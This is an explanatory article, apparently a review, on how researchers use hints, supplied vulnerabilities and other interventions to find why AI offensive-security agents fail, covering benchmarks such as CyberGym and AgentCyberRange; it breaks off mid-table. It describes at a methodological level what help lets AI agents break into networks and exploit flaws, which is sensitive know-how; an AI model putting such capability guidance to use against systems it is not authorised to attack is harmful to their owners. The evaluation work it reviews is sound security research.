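# Counterfactual interventions that isolate why offensive security agents fail

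## Why failed attacks are hard to explain and how interventions help

An offensive security agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop to find and exploit weaknesses in a system it is instructed to attack. Companies want these agents for penetration testing, which means attacking their own systems to find weaknesses before someone else does. AI developers and governments also run them to estimate how much damage a given model could do.

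The model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold to act. The scaffold is the software around the model, made up of prompts, tools, memory and the loop that runs them. When the model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and adds the output to the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at once. The model then writes the next command, and this repeats until the agent reaches its goal, gives up, or runs out of the money, tokens or turns that researchers have allotted to it. In the simplest setup, raw shell tooling, the agent gets a command line with standard security programs and must write every command itself.

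Most attacks follow the same stages. The agent starts with reconnaissance, mapping the machines and services it can reach. It then looks for a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, and exploits it to get in. On a network, the agent may have to move from the first host to others, often using passwords it found along the way, before it reaches its goal, such as a particular file or control of a machine. Researchers stage these attacks in two kinds of setting. A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a security exercise in which the goal is to retrieve a secret string, the flag. A cyber range is an isolated simulated network for attack and defence exercises.

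Offensive security agents are usually scored pass or fail, which is convenient but not very informative. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this kind of scoring in reverse engineering, the work of figuring out what a compiled program does without its source code. A run that recovers the program's core algorithm but stops one step short of a solution gets the same zero as a run that never parsed the file, though the two need different fixes. To tell them apart, researchers read the log, which records every command and output.

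### Reading the logs

The obvious way to explain failures is to read the logs and sort them. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PENTESTGPT*, did this for three models that are now history: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. They took 13 practice machines from two training platforms and split the standard solution of each into steps, 182 in all. The chatbots could not run anything on their own, so certified penetration testers carried out whatever the model proposed, with instructions not to correct even clear errors, and reported the output back. GPT-4 completed 5 of the 13 machines and 95 of the 182 steps; GPT-3.5 managed one machine and 42 steps. Deng and colleagues then sorted the causes of failure over 195 trials:

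| Cause of failure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost track of earlier findings | 25 | 18 | 31 | 74 |
| Wrote a wrong command | 23 | 12 | 20 | 55 |
| Got stuck in a deadlock | 19 | 10 | 16 | 45 |
| Misread the output of a scan | 13 | 9 | 18 | 40 |
| Misread a program's source code | 16 | 11 | 10 | 37 |
| Could not build a working exploit | 11 | 15 | 8 | 34 |

The totals add up to 285, so some trials must carry several labels. The researchers used the ranking to decide what to fix, and built a tool around a task tree that keeps track of what the tester has already tried and found. But the top label covers at least two problems: old findings could drop out of the small context windows of the time, and the models gave more weight to recent material even when the whole conversation still fitted. A longer window fixes only the first problem.

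In the bottom row, GPT-4 has the most failures to craft an exploit, even though it was by far the strongest of the three models. This is the only row in which it does worse than GPT-3.5, probably because it got far enough to try more often. This is an error cascade, in which a failure at one stage keeps the agent from attempting later stages and so hides how well it would do them.

Failure counts from *VulnBot* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) suggest how much early failures can distort comparisons of later phases. *VulnBot* tested two open-weight models from Meta, Llama 3.3-70B and Llama 3.1-405B, on basic penetration-testing tasks, 220 runs in all, and assigned each of 203 failures to a phase. The larger model failed less often in exploitation (33 times against 45) but more often in reconnaissance (43 against 28), and runs that ended in reconnaissance never reached exploitation. If the 220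 runs were split evenly between the models and each failure belongs to the phase where the run stopped, 40 of the larger model's runs reached exploitation, compared with 55 of the smaller model's. The failure rates among those runs are 82.5% and 81.8%, so the larger model's apparent advantage in exploitation disappears. These rates still cover only runs in which the early stages went well, and the logs contain no evidence about exploitation for the 71 runs that ended in reconnaissance.

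Logs can also be misleading about the stages they cover. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes how one failed step can cascade into the symptoms an observer eventually sees. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a security example in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, in which an agent finds a password during reconnaissance, loses track of it, and later fails to log in. The visible error is the failed login, but better login commands would not help.

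Benkraouda and colleagues tested one such visible error. They ran nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families on 88 reverse-engineering challenges, and half of the 852 failed runs ended because the agent had spent its budget. Raising the budget from $3 to $5 per challenge rescued 14% of the targeted failures of Claude Opus 4.7 (four of 28) and 10% of those of GPT-5 (three of 29). GPT-5.3 Codex instead gave up in 98% of its failures, and prompts that told it to persist rescued 10–15% of them. Most of the other runs also used up the larger budget or ran into the next limit. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked competence, above all in working out what algorithm a program implements. That goes a little further than the data, since $5 is not vastly more than $3, but most of these agents clearly needed more than a somewhat larger budget.

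Outside security, researchers have measured how well failures can be diagnosed from logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of annotated failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several language models work together. The task is to identify the decisive error, the step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that language models identify this step correctly at best about 14% of the time. One reason is that the damaging step usually follows from an earlier decision.

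The reference labels are also unreliable. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the labels of 14 uncertain. In seven of those 14, they found no clear error at the step the annotators had marked. In nine, the agents had tried several plans in one session, each with its own mistake, so there was no single decisive step. GPT-5 named the right step in 53% of the 15 cases with solid labels and 7% of the uncertain ones, which suggests that part of the difficulty comes from asking for a single decisive step.

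Logs omit some causes of failure. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) points out that a command can change between the model and the tool, and that the log does not show what the tool received. A language model that judged whole logs in one go attributed 97 of 102 failures to the agent's model.

Larger samples do not remove the difficulty. According to *Failure as a Process* (2026), Mehtiyev and Assunção found in 9,374 runs of software-engineering agents that longer runs failed more often, but that this relation reversed after controlling for task difficulty. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) make the general point that someone labeling a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. They cite an earlier catalogue of agent failures whose compilers also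 found poor checking of results in many successful runs. Learning whether poor checking matters requires changing it and running the agent again.

### Changing one condition

An intervention is a deliberate change of one condition of a run, which researchers make to see whether the outcome changes. They compare it with a baseline run: the same task, model and budget without the intervention. If X is whatever they supply, then

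effect of X = success rate with X − success rate without X,

where both rates come from the same tasks, the same model and the same budget. The bottleneck is the missing ability or resource whose supply would raise success most, given everything else as it is. This definition does not require a failure to have one true cause, which is just as well, since Ma and colleagues found that several different repairs could each rescue the same failed task.

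In their 2026 study Deng and colleagues combined the two methods. They first sorted 200 failed logs from five systems and set apart the failures in which the agent had the right idea but lacked the tool, the syntax or the knowledge to carry it out. Then they tested the classification by giving the original PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, the tool documentation it had lacked. On 104 web security challenges its success rose from 27% to 38%, an effect of 11 percentage points. (Deng and colleagues also express this as a 41% relative improvement, which sounds like more.)

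The rescue rates from Reveree are weaker evidence than this sort of difference. Benkraouda and colleagues counted only what happened to earlier failures, with one attempt per challenge. Language model output is partly random, so an unchanged rerun would also have turned some failures into successes and some successes into failures. If anything, the larger budget helped even less than the 10–14% suggests. Shah accounts for this randomness by treating an intervention's effect as a shift in the distribution of outcomes across reruns, since a single failed run that succeeds on the second try is little evidence of an effect.

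Experiments of this kind are still fairly rare in research on agents. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, attributes this to the need for an environment that researchers can modify and replay, which irreversible actions, outside dependencies and cost make difficult. Security exercises have an advantage because researchers can reset a CTF challenge or cyber range after every attempt.

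Resuming a run from the middle is harder to do accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored seemingly identical snapshots of a test environment in which tools failed at random. The continuation differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases at a low failure rate and in 20 of 24 at a higher one, because the snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator. Starting every run from the beginning avoids this problem, but researchers can then compare only averages.

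### Three families of intervention

The simplest intervention is to give the agent information. A hint is partial information about the solution, placed in the prompt, such as which service to examine. Oracle knowledge is correct information that the agent would otherwise have to discover, such as which vulnerability is present. The agent's tools and loop stay the same, and it must still turn this information into a working attack. A large rise in the success rate suggests that discovery was the bottleneck. If the rate doesn't change, either the agent was already finding the information in most runs or something later in the attack still stops it.

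An abstraction layer is software that carries out a whole attack step at the agent's request. The agent still chooses which steps to take, against which machines, and in what order, but it no longer has to get the commands right. Incalmo, a system that replaces shell commands with high-level attack tasks, was developed from an analysis of logs from failed runs. Such a layer also adds some of its designers' expertise, because they decide which steps to offer.

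A context reset restarts the agent with an empty context window, with or without notes from its earlier work. Because it adds no new tools or information about the target, it tests whether the agent's own history is holding it back. There was some reason to suspect this in 2023, when Deng and colleagues saw models focus on their most recent task and neglect earlier findings. After a reset, the agent still has to do everything itself, and without notes it must repeat its reconnaissance. A restart also gives the agent a fresh attempt, so a fair baseline must have the same total budget. Otherwise, the experiment mostly measures the value of a second try.

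### A worked example

Suppose an attack has three stages (reconnaissance, finding the vulnerability, and exploitation) that succeed independently with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. The whole attack then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08. Supplying a stage means giving the agent the correct result for that stage, which raises the stage's probability of success to 1.

| Stage supplied | Success of the whole attack | Effect | Baseline ÷ assisted success |
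|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 8% | – | – |
| Reconnaissance | 16% | 8 points | 0.5 |
| Finding the vulnerability | 10% | 2 points | 0.8 |
| Exploitation | 40% | 32 points | 0.2 |

Exploitation is by far the biggest bottleneck, though someone who read only the logs would probably have picked reconnaissance. Out of 100 baseline runs, 50 fail in reconnaissance, 10 fail to find the vulnerability, 32 fail in exploitation and 8 succeed. Reconnaissance accounts for more than half of all failures, but fixing it perfectly raises success by only eight percentage points, because most of the runs it saves go on to fail at exploitation. Fixing exploitation raises success to 40%. Reconnaissance then becomes the bottleneck, and fixing it as well raises success to 80%.

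The last column of the table follows a rule. Write p₁, p₂, …, pₙ for the success rates of n independent stages. Baseline success is their product, P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Supplying stage k replaces pₖ by 1, so assisted success is P/pₖ. Divide the baseline by that, and only pₖ remains:

baseline success ÷ assisted success = success rate of the supplied stage.

This gives the success rate of a hidden stage from two pass-or-fail figures, so nobody has to judge from a log whether the stage went well.

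Dividing baseline success by assisted success gives an agent's success rate at a stage only if success at that stage is independent of success at later stages. Suppose an agent completes reconnaissance half the time. Let q be the chance that it finishes the attack after completing reconnaissance itself, and q′ the chance that it finishes after being given the results. Baseline success is 0.5 × q and assisted success is q′, so their ratio is 0.5 only if q and q′ are equal. They will differ if, for example, some targets are easy at every stage and others are hard at every stage.

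The rates must also be per attempt. Many studies report pass@k, the share of tasks solved in at least one of k attempts. With five independent attempts at the attack above, the baseline of 8% becomes 34%, and the 16% with reconnaissance supplied becomes 58%. The ratio is then 0.59, although reconnaissance still succeeds half the time. PentestGPT's figures of 27% and 38% come from an evaluation that took the best of three attempts, so dividing one by the other would not give the chance that the agent gets its tools to work.

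The rule does not work on the hardest targets. If exploitation never succeeds, the attack fails every time, whether or not the agent is given the reconnaissance results. The rule then divides zero by zero, so the success rate of reconnaissance remains unknown.

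## Graded hints in cyber ranges

Several groups have run agents on the same tasks repeatedly, adding a piece of information to the prompt each time, to see which addition raises the success rate. This narrows down the bottleneck better than a single hint does, although a hint level often reveals more than its label suggests.

### CyberGym's four levels

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, set the pattern with 1,507 flaws that Google's automated testing service had found in 188 open-source projects. CyberGym is not a cyber range. The agent gets a project's source code and has to write an input that triggers one particular flaw. To score it, the researchers run the input on the last version before the repair and on the repaired version, and only the unrepaired one may crash. They defined four levels of help:

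- **Level 0:** the source code alone.
- **Level 1:** also a short description of the flaw, with its approximate location, type and cause. This is the standard task.
- **Level 2:** also a trace of the crash, with function names, files and line numbers.
- **Level 3:** also the repair itself and the repaired source code.

The levels imitate real situations. Level 0 represents searching for unknown flaws, and Level 3 represents an attacker studying a published patch before everyone has installed it.

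In 2025, GPT-4.1 running in OpenHands, a general coding scaffold, triggered 3.5% of the flaws at Level 0 and 9.4% (141 of 1,507) at Level 1, which adds a description of the flaw. The median description is 24 words long. Wang and colleagues report that also providing the crash trace and the repair greatly increased success.

The ratio rule gives 3.5 ÷ 9.4 = 0.37, which would mean the agent located the right flaw in more than a third of its unaided runs. That is hard to believe for one particular bug when the median project has 387,000 lines of code. More likely, the flaws it found unaided were also the easiest to trigger, in which case the two stages are not independent and the ratio is too high.

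Level 0 is also a slightly different task, because the agent may look for any flaw but only the recorded one counts. During their evaluation, Wang and colleagues collected 759 inputs that crashed even the repaired programs, and some of these exposed previously unreported flaws. An agent that finds a real bug elsewhere in the code fails at Level 0, so part of the gain from the description comes from telling the agent which bug counts.

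The description might also help a model recall a flaw from its training data. Of the 142 flaws disclosed after GPT-4.1's training cutoff, the agent triggered five without the description and eight with it, a gain of two percentage points. The gain on older flaws was about six points. With counts this small, the difference between the two gains could easily be chance, and Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between old and new flaws at Level 1.

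The 2025 percentages are long out of date, though the idea of adding information in levels has held up better. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst argues that the difference between scores of 90% and 95% may now reflect quirks of the benchmark more than skill, and calls for tests that include finding an unknown flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) moves toward this by covering the whole path from discovery to repair.

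### A rough plan, then partial code

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), the report on model tests that OpenAI published at release, describes two small cyber ranges in which OpenAI used graded help. In the online retailer scenario, the agent starts on one machine in a shop's network and has to steal data from cloud storage. On the way, it must find an administrator's password on a poorly protected server, log into the shop, and get the web server to run its commands. In the smaller privilege escalation scenario, the agent must find a password on one machine, use it to enter another, and exploit a flaw there to gain full control.

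OpenAI ran each scenario in three configurations. In normal runs, the model got the goal and a login key. In hinted runs, it also got a rough plan, and in solver-code runs, it got part of the code that solves the scenario. OpenAI ran 30 trials per configuration for the retailer scenario and 16 for privilege escalation. It repeated the tests for its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers a product from the o3 family that can browse the web and use a terminal.

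| Scenario | Normal | Rough plan | Solver code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online retailer | No solves; models found the servers but seldom the password | No solves; models got the password and login page, then stalled at running commands on the web server | o3, o4-mini and ChatGPT agent solved it |
| Privilege escalation | No solves; o4-mini reached every milestone short of the final exploit | No solves, though models generally got further | o3, o4-mini and ChatGPT agent solved it, as did the older o1 and o3-mini |

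The rough plan did not improve final success, but the retailer's milestones show that it got the models past the first bottleneck and up to another one. The ratio rule would divide zero by zero here, and counting intermediate steps is a way around that. The counts are rough, however. OpenAI left out some necessary steps that were hard to detect, and it suspects that ChatGPT agent often guessed the web server's username without having broken into the server that held it.

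According to OpenAI, the plan identified the relevant components as well as the rough order in which to attack them. The better progress in hinted runs could therefore come from knowing where to look, knowing what to do next, or both.

Solver code is harder still to interpret because it supplies almost everything. In the retailer scenario, the hinted models stalled at the step of running commands on the web server, and OpenAI says they could not identify a way in. The code showed them the way in and also handled part of the exploitation. Naming the flaw without supplying code would have separated these two kinds of help. Privilege escalation is a little clearer, at least for o4-mini, which reached the final exploit unaided but failed to execute it.

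GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini struggled with the retailer scenario even when they had the code for a nearly complete solution, which they did not always read properly. OpenAI attributes the success of o3 and o4-mini to better use of tools and to staying focused on the objective.

OpenAI scored the normal and hinted runs by pass@12 and the solver-code runs by pass@1. The mismatch favours the runs without solver code, which had twelve attempts and still solved nothing, so it cannot explain the jump. Zero solves in 30 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10% per attempt, and zero in 16 with up to about 17%. The results therefore show that success without solver code was rare for these models in 2025, not that it was impossible.

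### AgentCyberRange

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) applies CyberGym's idea of levels to whole networks and running websites. The benchmark has two tracks with separate sets of hints.

The web track contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, including shops, blogs and administration systems. Of these, 56 were publicly known and 18 were undisclosed. The researchers planted the other 36 behind ordinary application routes, so that an agent has to explore before it can exploit them. The agent sees only the running website. To score, it must submit an attack that produces a real effect, such as reading a secret value from the database, at the address on file. The levels are:

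- **No hint:** the address of the application.
- **Addresses:** also the address within the application of each vulnerable page or function.
- **Types:** also the type of vulnerability at each address.

The post-exploitation track contains eight ranges with 156 internal hosts. Only 43 of the hosts belong to an intended attack path, and the rest are decoys or supporting machines. Some ranges also have antivirus software or a simulated defender that reacts to noisy behaviour. Although post-exploitation usually means what an attacker does after getting in, agents here first have to break into an entry machine. The score is the share of targets compromised. The levels are:

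- **No hint:** the addresses of the entry points.
- **Topology:** also a map of the internal network, with its subnets and the machines that connect them.
- **Named weaknesses:** also the specific vulnerabilities on particular hosts, and in some cases details such as where a leaked password is.

The evaluation covered six systems, each a model in a command-line coding scaffold: GPT-5.5 in Codex, Qwen-3.7-Max in Qwen Code, Kimi-2.6 in Kimi Code, and Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code. Agents had 150 steps per web application and 500 per range, with a two-hour limit for either. These limits were the same at every level.

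Liu and colleagues report two measures under the name pass@3. Pass@3 (Avg.) is the per-attempt success rate, averaged over three attempts. Pass@3 (Max) is the usual pass@3, which counts a task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeds. The tables below label these measures "average" and "any of three", respectively.

### Web exploitation: addresses and types

| Web success, % | Average: no hint | Average: addresses | Average: + types | Any of three: no hint | Any of three: addresses | Any of three: + types |
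|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 28.2 | 47.3 | 43.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 26.4 | 34.5 | 38.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 15.5 | 26.4 | 25.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 18.2 | 30.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 20.9 | 33.6 | 41.8 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 17.3 |
| Mean of six | 10.4 | 19.3 | 20.4 | 19.5 | 31.7 | 35.0 |

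On pass@3 (Max), the addresses added 12.12 percentage points on average and the types another 3.33. On the per-attempt measure the gains were 8.9 and 1.1 points. The headline result for GPT-5.5, a rise from 16.1% to 33.0% with hints, is therefore almost entirely the effect of the addresses. Knowing the types added less than one point. (Liu and colleagues also mention a gain of up to 21.81 points from the addresses, but the largest one in their detailed results is 19.09, for GPT-5.5 on any of three.)

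The effect of adding flaw types to the hints is hard to distinguish from noise. For three systems, adding them lowered the number of flaws found in at least one of three runs. GPT-5.5, for example, fell from 52 to 48. The agents still had every address, so either the extra detail distracted them or the runs varied. Variation is enough to explain the drop, since GPT-5.5 found 31 different flaws across its three runs without hints, and the reported averages imply that only five of them turned up in all three.

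When Qwen-3.7-Max got the types, its pass@1 fell from 26.4% to 12.7%, its three-run average slipped from 21.5% to 20.0%, and its any-of-three score rose from 33.6% to 41.8%. Someone could therefore report the same hint as harmful, irrelevant or helpful, depending on the measure. The average uses all three runs and is the best guide to what a single attempt achieves. The any-of-three score rose because the runs overlapped less in the flaws they found.

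### Is finding the address the bottleneck?

Liu and colleagues conclude that finding endpoints, the addresses at which an application accepts requests, is "one of the dominant bottlenecks" in web exploitation. The large gain from supplying the addresses supports this, as does their analysis of failed runs, in which agents stuck to common pages. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of flaws that were two interactions away from the start page, but only 11% of those six interactions away. But deep pages could also be harder to exploit once an agent reaches them. Comparing detection rates at the same depths in runs with the addresses supplied would show whether the gap closes.

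The ratio rule allows a further test. Treat an attack on a web flaw as two stages: finding the address, and doing everything after that. For GPT-5.5 the per-attempt figures give

success at finding the address = 16.1 ÷ 32.1 = 0.50.

The any-of-three figures would give a ratio of 0.60, which is too high because they are not per-attempt rates. The other systems' per-attempt ratios range from 0.25 (Kimi-2.6) to 0.71 (Claude Opus 4.7).

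GPT-5.5 finds about half the addresses and exploits about a third of those it is given. Supplying every address raises its success rate from 16% to 32%. Perfect exploitation would raise it to 50% if the stages are independent, because the model would then succeed wherever it found the address. Exploitation is therefore the bigger bottleneck by the definition used here. The same is true of the other five systems. For each of them, the ratio of its success rate without the addresses to its success rate with them is higher than its success rate with them.

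The weak point in this argument is its assumption of independence. Addresses that an agent finds itself may well lead to easier flaws, as they probably did in CyberGym. If so, the true rate of finding addresses is below 0.50 and this stage matters more. For the ranking to flip, GPT-5.5 would have to exploit more than half of the flaws whose addresses it finds itself, compared with a third of those whose addresses it is given, which is quite possible. Claude Opus 4.7 would have to exploit more than 71%, compared with 21%, which is less plausible.

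Besides being spared a search, the agent also learns from the address hint how many flaws are recorded and that each address is worth attacking, because every flaw is listed separately. This would help even an agent that had already visited a page and moved on. Runs with the addresses took about as long as those without them (26 minutes against 28 for GPT-5.5), so the hint probably redirected effort more than it prevented agents from quitting early.

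Some of that effort earned no credit because, without hints, agents sometimes reported valid vulnerabilities that were missing from the benchmark's reference list. One of these, which GPT-5.5 found in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image workflows, was previously unknown. As in CyberGym, the baseline therefore understates what agents can find unaided, and the gain from giving them the addresses overstates how poorly they search.

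Even when the hints supplied every address and type, GPT-5.5 failed on 67% of the web flaws per attempt and on 56% in all three attempts. The per-attempt failure rate averaged 80% across the six systems. These failures are the clearest evidence against treating discovery as the main obstacle. The agents still had to work out the right inputs and turn a known weakness into a demonstrated effect, and they usually could not do so within the 150 steps shared among all of an application's flaws. Finding addresses is the largest bottleneck that the web hints could reveal, but no hint level tested the effect of giving the agent a working exploit.

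### Post-exploitation: a map and named weaknesses

| Post-exploitation success, % | Average: no hint | Average: topology | Average: + weaknesses | Any of three: no hint | Any of three: topology | Any of three: + weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7 | 32.5 | 46.3 | 43.9 | 43.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 30.1 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 41.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 14.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
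| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.2 | 10.6 | 16.2 | 19.5 | 14.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 13.0 | 13.0 | 17.9 | 19.5 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 22.0 |
| Mean of six | 14.8 | 13.9 | 23.0 | 22.8 | 22.8 | 36.2 |

The map of the network added 0.00 points on pass@3 (Max), and the named weaknesses then added 13.42 points. GPT-5.5's per-attempt success rose from 31.7% to 46.3% over both steps, and the map contributed less than one point of that gain.

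The average change was zero because Qwen-3.7-Max gained 7.3 points, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-2.6 together lost as much, and three systems stayed the same. The any-of-three scores are all multiples of 1/41, so they seem to come from 41 targets, each worth 2.4 points. If so, the average reflects only three targets gained and three lost, which makes it less precise than an exact zero suggests.

Liu and colleagues excluded twelve Claude Opus 4.7 trials from the model's rates because they ended in refusals on safety grounds. If the refusals were unevenly spread across ranges or levels, the model's scores at different levels do not cover the same tasks. Its runs with the map were also shorter, averaging 70 minutes compared with 92 without it, so its drop from 15.0% to 10.6% may have little to do with the map.

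A map might not help an agent. An agent that never gets past the entry machine can't use it. For an agent that does get inside, the map shows how the subnets connect, but not which hosts are worth attacking. Most hosts in these ranges have no exploitable weakness, and Liu and colleagues found that agents wasted many steps on such hosts.

The named weaknesses solve that problem, but they give the agent several kinds of information at once: which hosts to attack, which flaws those hosts have, and sometimes where to find a password. Each kind addresses a different failure. In one range, the agents broke into a company wiki but didn't search it systematically for the login details to the next system. None of the six systems completed this path without hints, and neither did PentestGPT-V2, the specialized agent from Deng and colleagues' 2026 study. A pointer to the password would help there, while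 the name of a flaw would help an agent stuck on the wrong host. The 13.42 points combine all of these effects.

The ratio rule does not work well here either. For the map, it gives values above 1 for four of the six systems, and a success rate cannot exceed 1. For the named weaknesses, it gives 0.70 for GPT-5.5, but the share of targets compromised isn't the product of a few stages. Each captured host can give the agent access to others, so improvements compound. In a chain of three hosts, each of which falls with probability 0.5 once the agent reaches it, the expected share captured is (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) ÷ 3, or 29%. Raising the probability to 0.7 increases the share to 51%. The ratio of the shares is 0.57, while the ratio of the probabilities is 0.71.

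### The combination nobody ran

The levels in CyberGym and AgentCyberRange are nested, meaning that each one keeps all the information from the level before. Two pieces of information can be combined in four ways, and a nested design covers three of them. These are the mean any-of-three scores for post-exploitation:

| | Without topology | With topology |
|---|---|---|
| **Without named weaknesses** | 22.8% | 22.8% |
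| **With named weaknesses** | not tested | 36.2% |

If the missing score, for agents given only the named weaknesses, were also about 36%, the map would add nothing. If it were about 23%, neither hint would help alone, because agents would need the map to reach the hosts and the weaknesses to attack them. Liu and colleagues' results fit both cases, since the credit each hint receives depends on the order in which they added it. They lean towards a joint effect when they call topology alone "insufficient", and they may be right.

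In the web track, hints about the vulnerability type could add more than the measured 3.33 points if agents received them without the exact address. An agent that has the address can often discover the type by testing, so the hint then adds little. Without the address, the type could guide the search. For instance, an agent that knows a shop has a flaw in its file uploads would look for upload pages first. Testing this combination in both tracks, with all six systems and three attempts each, would have taken 414 runs on top of the 1,242 that the design already required.

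## Supplying the correct vulnerability before exploitation

The graded hints mixed several kinds of information. A more direct test gives the agent the correct vulnerability, so the agent only has to exploit it.

### With and without the public description

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 vulnerabilities, first with a description of each flaw and then without it. One-day vulnerabilities are publicly known flaws that many system owners have not yet patched. Fourteen of the 15 came from the CVE database, a public catalogue that gives each software flaw an identifier and a short description. The agent had a terminal, a browser, web search and a code interpreter.

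| GPT-4, 15 vulnerabilities | With description | Without description |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited in at least one of five attempts | 13 (87%) | 1 (7%) |
| Success rate per attempt | 40% | not reported |
| Identified the flaw in at least one of five attempts | supplied | 5 (33%) |
| Average number of actions | 24.3 | 21.3 |

Supplying the description raised pass@5 by 80 percentage points. With only 15 flaws, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 60–98% with the description and 0–32% without it, but they do not overlap, so the description clearly helped. The much-quoted 87% counts a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts succeeded, and a single attempt succeeded less than half the time. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, exploited none of the flaws even with the description.

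GPT-4 probably did not rely on memorized knowledge of the flaws. Eleven of the 15 became public after its training cutoff, and it exploited nine of those when given their descriptions.

Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, rejected Fang and colleagues' conclusions within weeks. He points out that the data set is small, public, and mostly made up of common types of web flaw. Using public flaws matters because the agent could search the web. A description contains the terms needed to find a published exploit, so it may have led the agent to a ready-made attack as well as to the flaw. Running both conditions without web search would separate these effects. Fang and colleagues also withheld their prompt, at OpenAI's request, which makes the experiment harder to repeat.

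The paper concludes that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it. But the unaided agent identified the correct flaw in five cases and exploited only one of them, which suggests that identification is not the whole problem.

That depends on how often the agent identified the flaws. If it named each flaw in only one of five attempts, it had a single chance to exploit each, and at 40% per attempt it would have exploited about two. It would then exploit one or none about a third of the time by chance. If it named all five flaws on every attempt, it should have exploited about four, and one is surprisingly few. In that case, the description must have supplied more than the flaw's identity, such as how to trigger it.

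Fang and colleagues also noticed that the unaided agent tended to choose one type of attack and try variations of it without going back to consider another. The abstract of a follow-up paper on teams of agents, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, likewise attributes single agents' poor results to trouble exploring many vulnerabilities and planning far ahead. According to *xOffense* (2025), the teams, which also ran on GPT-4, exploited 18% of 14 web flaws per attempt and 42% in the best of five, without descriptions. These flaws differed from the 15 used to test the unaided agent, so the gain over its 7% is only suggestive, but a better search may make up for some of the missing information.

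*CVE-Bench* (2025) repeated the comparison with three agents on real flaws in web applications and found a much smaller effect. The agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws without the description and up to 25% with it. When scored on its best of five attempts, AutoGPT did better without the description, because it found easier flaws than the ones described. Unlike CyberGym, CVE-Bench gave credit for such finds, so the description could steer an agent towards a harder target.

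The size of the CVE-Bench effect is uncertain. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the best original results as 10.0% without the description and 12.5% with it, but notes that a later audit found validity problems in the original evaluation.

All of these models are old. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, built working exploits on its own for eight of 18 recently patched Firefox flaws. The patches showed where the flaws were, so this also tests exploitation with discovery already done, on a far harder target than most of the 2024 web flaws. The 44% success rate does not measure how much the patches helped, which would require runs without them.

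### Injecting the identifier when reconnaissance fails

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, built the same intervention into their test procedure to keep failed reconnaissance from causing a chain of later errors. They assembled 70 web testbeds, each with one publicly known flaw as the target. The largest group, 27 testbeds, contains injection flaws, which let an attacker's input run as a command or database query. The rest involve access control, file handling, configuration, and the unsafe rebuilding of program objects from stored data.

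A run has two phases. In the first, the agent investigates the application and must name the CVE identifier of the target flaw. If it fails, the test software pauses the run and puts the correct identifier into the prompt. Yu and colleagues call this ground-truth injection. In the second phase, the agent tries to exploit the flaw, whether it found the identifier itself or received it. Each phase has its own measure:

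targeted vulnerability recall (TVR) = targets correctly identified ÷ all targets

functional success rate (FSR) = targets exploited ÷ targets that entered the exploitation phase.

An exploit counts only if it produces the expected effect, such as control of the server.

In a separate intervention, Yu and colleagues tested every agent with and without a knowledge base of proof-of-concept templates, which are standardized sample attacks that demonstrate flaws. The knowledge base helped agents both identify and exploit flaws.

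Five open-source agents ran on 50 of the testbeds, all using Gemini 3 Pro. Two of them, HexStrike-AI and CyberStrikeAI, also ran on all 70 testbeds, with Gemini 3 Pro and with GPT-5.

### Where the 90% and the 50% come from

The headline result is that agents exploit up to 90% of the flaws when they have accurate information, but identify only about 50% on their own. That looks like a gap of 40 points between exploitation and reconnaissance. But the 90% comes from runs with the knowledge base and the 50% from runs without it. These are the results under matched conditions:

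| Agent (Gemini 3 Pro, 50 testbeds) | TVR, no base | FSR, no base | FSR − TVR | TVR, with base | FSR, with base | FSR − TVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HexStrike-AI | 54% | 66% | +12 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
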